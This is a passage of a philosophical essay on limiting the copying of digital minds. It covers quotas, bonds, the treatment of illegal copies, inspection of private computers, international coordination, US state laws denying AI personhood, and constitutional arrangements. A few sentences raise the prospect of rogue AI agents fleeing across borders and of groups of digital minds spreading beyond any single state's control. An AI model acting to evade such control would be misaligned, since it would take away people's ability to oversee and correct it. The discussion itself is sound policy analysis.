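This is a good reason for stricter limits on companies than on individual minds. A company might have to post a bond and show that the copies would have decent lives and that the original had agreed to be copied. Bostrom and Shulman think that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, so the original's consent should matter even when a permit is available.

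A company could try to evade the stricter rules by employing minds that wanted to copy themselves whenever it needed staff. Officials would then have to look at who paid for the copies and who profited from their work. Immigration officials already make similar judgements about humans, often clumsily and with intrusive questions, when they decide whether a marriage is real or was arranged for a visa.

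### Good lives that nobody starts

If digital minds would have excellent lives, an obvious objection to a quota is that fewer of them will live. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on some views about the value of creating good lives, failing to fill the future with such minds would be an existential catastrophe, because most of what could have been valuable would never exist.

The lives a quota prevents count against it, even if we give existing people some extra weight. They wouldn't count if we had a duty only to make existing people happy, and none to create happy people. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Few people accept that, and they are more likely to give existing people only some extra weight.

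A better reply is that the limit could be temporary. Bostrom and Shulman observe that, on theories that add up everybody's welfare, it doesn't matter when or where good lives occur, so most of those lives could be far away and in the distant future. A limit that lasted for a century while humans and digital minds learned to live together would then lose only a small part of the possible good. A permanent limit would be much harder to defend on such theories, unless it applied only to Earth.

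There is also an argument for never making some of these minds, which Shulman and Bostrom attribute to the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Beings with a much greater capacity for well-being than ours might have a stronger claim to scarce resources, and we might have to give them nearly everything. So it might be reasonable not to create them. People who decide not to have a child because they can't afford one reason in a similar way, so the argument may not be as selfish as it sounds.

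Does a stored state also have a claim of its own to be run? *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah have denied legal personhood to AI but have laws declaring that embryos are people. Some defenders of embryos appeal to what an embryo could become, and that argument could also apply to an AI system. A stored state that nobody is running is somewhat like a frozen embryo, but it could become any number of people. If potential gave each of them a right to exist, we could never respect all those rights.

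### Copies made illegally

Some people would make copies illegally, and those copies would have done nothing wrong. Officials who deleted them would be killing innocent people to enforce a limit on births. A just limit would therefore have to treat illegal copying as the maker's crime and the copies as its victims, or at least as bystanders.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state could give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This would give people less reason to make such copies and reduce the harm if they did. Such a limit seems to conflict with the principle that a mind's origin should not affect its moral status, but they hold that beings with equal status don't always have to be treated equally.

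Human cases suggest where the line might be. In China, many parents who had broken the one-child rule could not register the child, who then had trouble going to school or seeing a doctor. The 2010 census found about 13 million unregistered people, and in 2016 the government ordered officials to register everyone. In 1982, the American Supreme Court ruled that Texas could not deny free schooling to children who had entered the country illegally. It thought it unjust to punish them for what their parents had done.

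By the same reasoning, illegally made copies should have protection, electricity and the right to work. A reduced vote, perhaps through vote sharing, is easier to justify, because it takes away something the maker hoped to gain by copying. But Carens's argument for full membership would still apply to a copy that has lived in a society for decades.

If a hacker made a million of these copies, each costing $1,000 a year to run, the public would have to pay $1 billion a year, which the hacker could hardly repay. The state could pause some of the copies and restart them when it could afford to run them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar for the first powerful AI systems. They propose preserving these systems' stored states so that we can compensate the systems later. Pausing a mind against its will, though, would be like putting a healthy person into a coma because of a housing shortage.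 The mind would not notice the wait, but it might wake to find that its friends had died or forgotten it.

### Inspecting private computers

A limit on copying works only if the authorities can find out who is running digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman accept that this would mean monitoring privately owned computers. They also give another reason to monitor them, since somebody could secretly create, imprison or torture a digital mind on a private computer. Society may therefore need something like the services that protect children from abuse.

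Illegal copies would be easier to find if they needed more hardware. If a digital mind needs four or five of today's chips, it draws less power than a home charger for an electric car, so someone could easily hide one at home. A thousand such minds would draw as much power as several thousand homes, which an electricity company would notice. Mass copying, which we have most reason to prevent, would therefore be much easier to detect than a single illegal descendant. But if dozens of minds can run on one chip, as AI agents already do, someone could hide hundreds of them in a basement.

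Inspections would threaten privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memories of everything else. If the inspector's source code were public, everyone could check how it worked. This might protect privacy better than a human police officer could, though cryptography may make some crimes easier to hide. The inspector might itself be a mind. If so, making a new one for each visit and deleting it afterwards would be the kind of copying and deletion the state was trying to prevent.

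Open-borders advocates already object to what border guards do, and they would have reason to worry about inspectors who enforce a limit on copying. Border guards mostly question people who want to enter, but these inspectors could examine the computer of anyone in the country.

### One permissive country

Suppose nineteen countries let their digital populations grow by 1% a year, and a twentieth lets its own double every year. Each country starts with a million digital minds. After ten years the nineteen have about 21 million between them, while the twentieth has just over a billion, or 98% of the total. If digital minds may settle wherever they like, the nineteen countries' limits have achieved very little.

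Many of those billion minds wouldn't need to move. A copy in the permissive country could do accounts for a firm in Denmark, as office workers in India do now, and Danish wages would fall whether or not Denmark let the copy in. A Danish limit on copying might protect Denmark's basic income fund and elections, but it could not protect wages.

A treaty that covered every country would solve this problem, but each government would be tempted to break it to get cheap labour. Bostrom and Shulman discuss AI systems that two rivals could build together to enforce their agreements. They also warn that groups of digital minds with a shared goal could spread across several countries, and that no single state could then control them.

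Countries with similar limits on copying could agree to keep their borders open to one another's digital minds and check those that came from elsewhere. Much of Europe does something like this for humans, with no routine checks at internal borders but checks at the outer ones. An official at the outer border would ask a digital mind whether it was made lawfully or came with a bond.

To that extent, limits on copying bring back border control. A mind that failed the check would already exist and have a life of its own, and it would have the same complaint as Huemer's hungry man. The policy would still be better than an ordinary closed border if officials turned away far fewer minds. But it could avoid turning anyone away only if every country limited copying.

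Illegally made copies might also flee abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks whether a country must hand over a rogue AI agent that has crossed its border. Ordinary extradition would be a reasonable model if the agent had committed a crime. But an agent whose only offence was existing without a permit, and who would face deletion at home, would look much more like a refugee.

### Laws against AI personhood

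Several American states have taken nearly the opposite approach, denying AI systems membership but leaving companies free to make as many as they like. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such "exclusion bills" since 2022. Four of them, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have passed laws that prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, which broadly means the systems can't hold rights.

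Another bill, in Ohio, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, running a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). It was still in a House committee in April 2026. Tony Rost reports in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and that a lawsuit against Utah's law was pending in June. Support extends beyond Republicans. In September a Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed a bill to stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

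*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) goes further than these bills. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed it, including Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories oppose legal personhood for any AI system, and they want nobody to design one that would deserve it. They also oppose designs that let AI systems replicate themselves, though ruling out such designs would not stop a company from running a million copies of its own system.

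| Policy | Making digital minds | Membership for those that exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds or quotas on copying | Limited | Open |
| State exclusion laws | Unlimited | Refused |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Opposed, if they would deserve personhood | Refused |

The exclusion laws have practical advantages, since they need no inspectors and would stop a company from creating millions of voters. AI Frontiers grants that property rights could help a powerful AI system accumulate wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. Many of the laws' sponsors also want to prevent companies from blaming their software for accidents. Others have religious reasons, such as the belief that only humans bear the image of God.

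It may also be wise to refuse AI systems rights before anyone mass-produces them, since a billion new voters would be unlikely to vote to give up their rights. Without a law excluding AI systems from rights, courts could recognise such rights gradually. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, notes that American law develops by analogy and that corporate rights might serve as an analogy for AI rights. AI systems have no legal rights at present, so the main effect of an exclusion law is to stop judges from extending rights to them in this way.

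Critics object that legislators are settling a question that scientists have not settled. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median answer was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. None of the laws has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the evidence. He suggests that such a law should expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that they should have to reconsider it if a body like the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

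Refusing all legal status might also make humans less safe. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers describes, argue that an advanced AI system that could own property and sign contracts would have something to lose by breaking the law. For example, a judge might cut it off from computing power. Nobody knows whether this would work. AI Frontiers prefers narrower bans, such as one on AI voting, which would deal with mass-produced voters and leave other questions open.

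The exclusion laws protect elections from swamping, but not wages. A company in Idaho could run a billion digital workers, and denying them rights would not make human workers any better off. If the digital workers were minds with interests of their own, the state would also have an underclass of a billion, which is roughly what Bostrom and Shulman hope to prevent.

The Declaration would avoid that if everyone followed it, because nobody would make a digital mind with a claim to membership. This is probably the simplest protection for humans, though it gives up the good lives such minds might have had. It also depends on developers being able to tell when a design would deserve personhood. If a developer made such a mind by mistake, the Declaration would still deny the mind legal personhood, and so punish it for its maker's error.

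Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think we cannot choose whether to respect a being that really is a person, so no statute could settle the matter. But we can choose whether to create artificial persons, and they think doing so without considering the consequences would be a serious mistake. Their position fits limiting the creation of artificial persons much better than refusing them membership.

### One constitution or two?

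Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution, and the answer also affects who may limit copying. Under a shared constitution, digital minds would be citizens and have a say in the quota. If their votes counted equally and they were already the majority, they could abolish it. To prevent that, humans would need either a special voting rule or a quota set before digital minds became the majority.

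If humans and digital minds had separate constitutions, digital minds would control their own numbers, as countries do now, and humans could only negotiate with them. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls argued that a people that fails to regulate its numbers may not make up for it by migrating into another people's territory without their consent. Under his rule, digital minds could multiply as fast as they liked on their own hardware, and humans could close their border to them.
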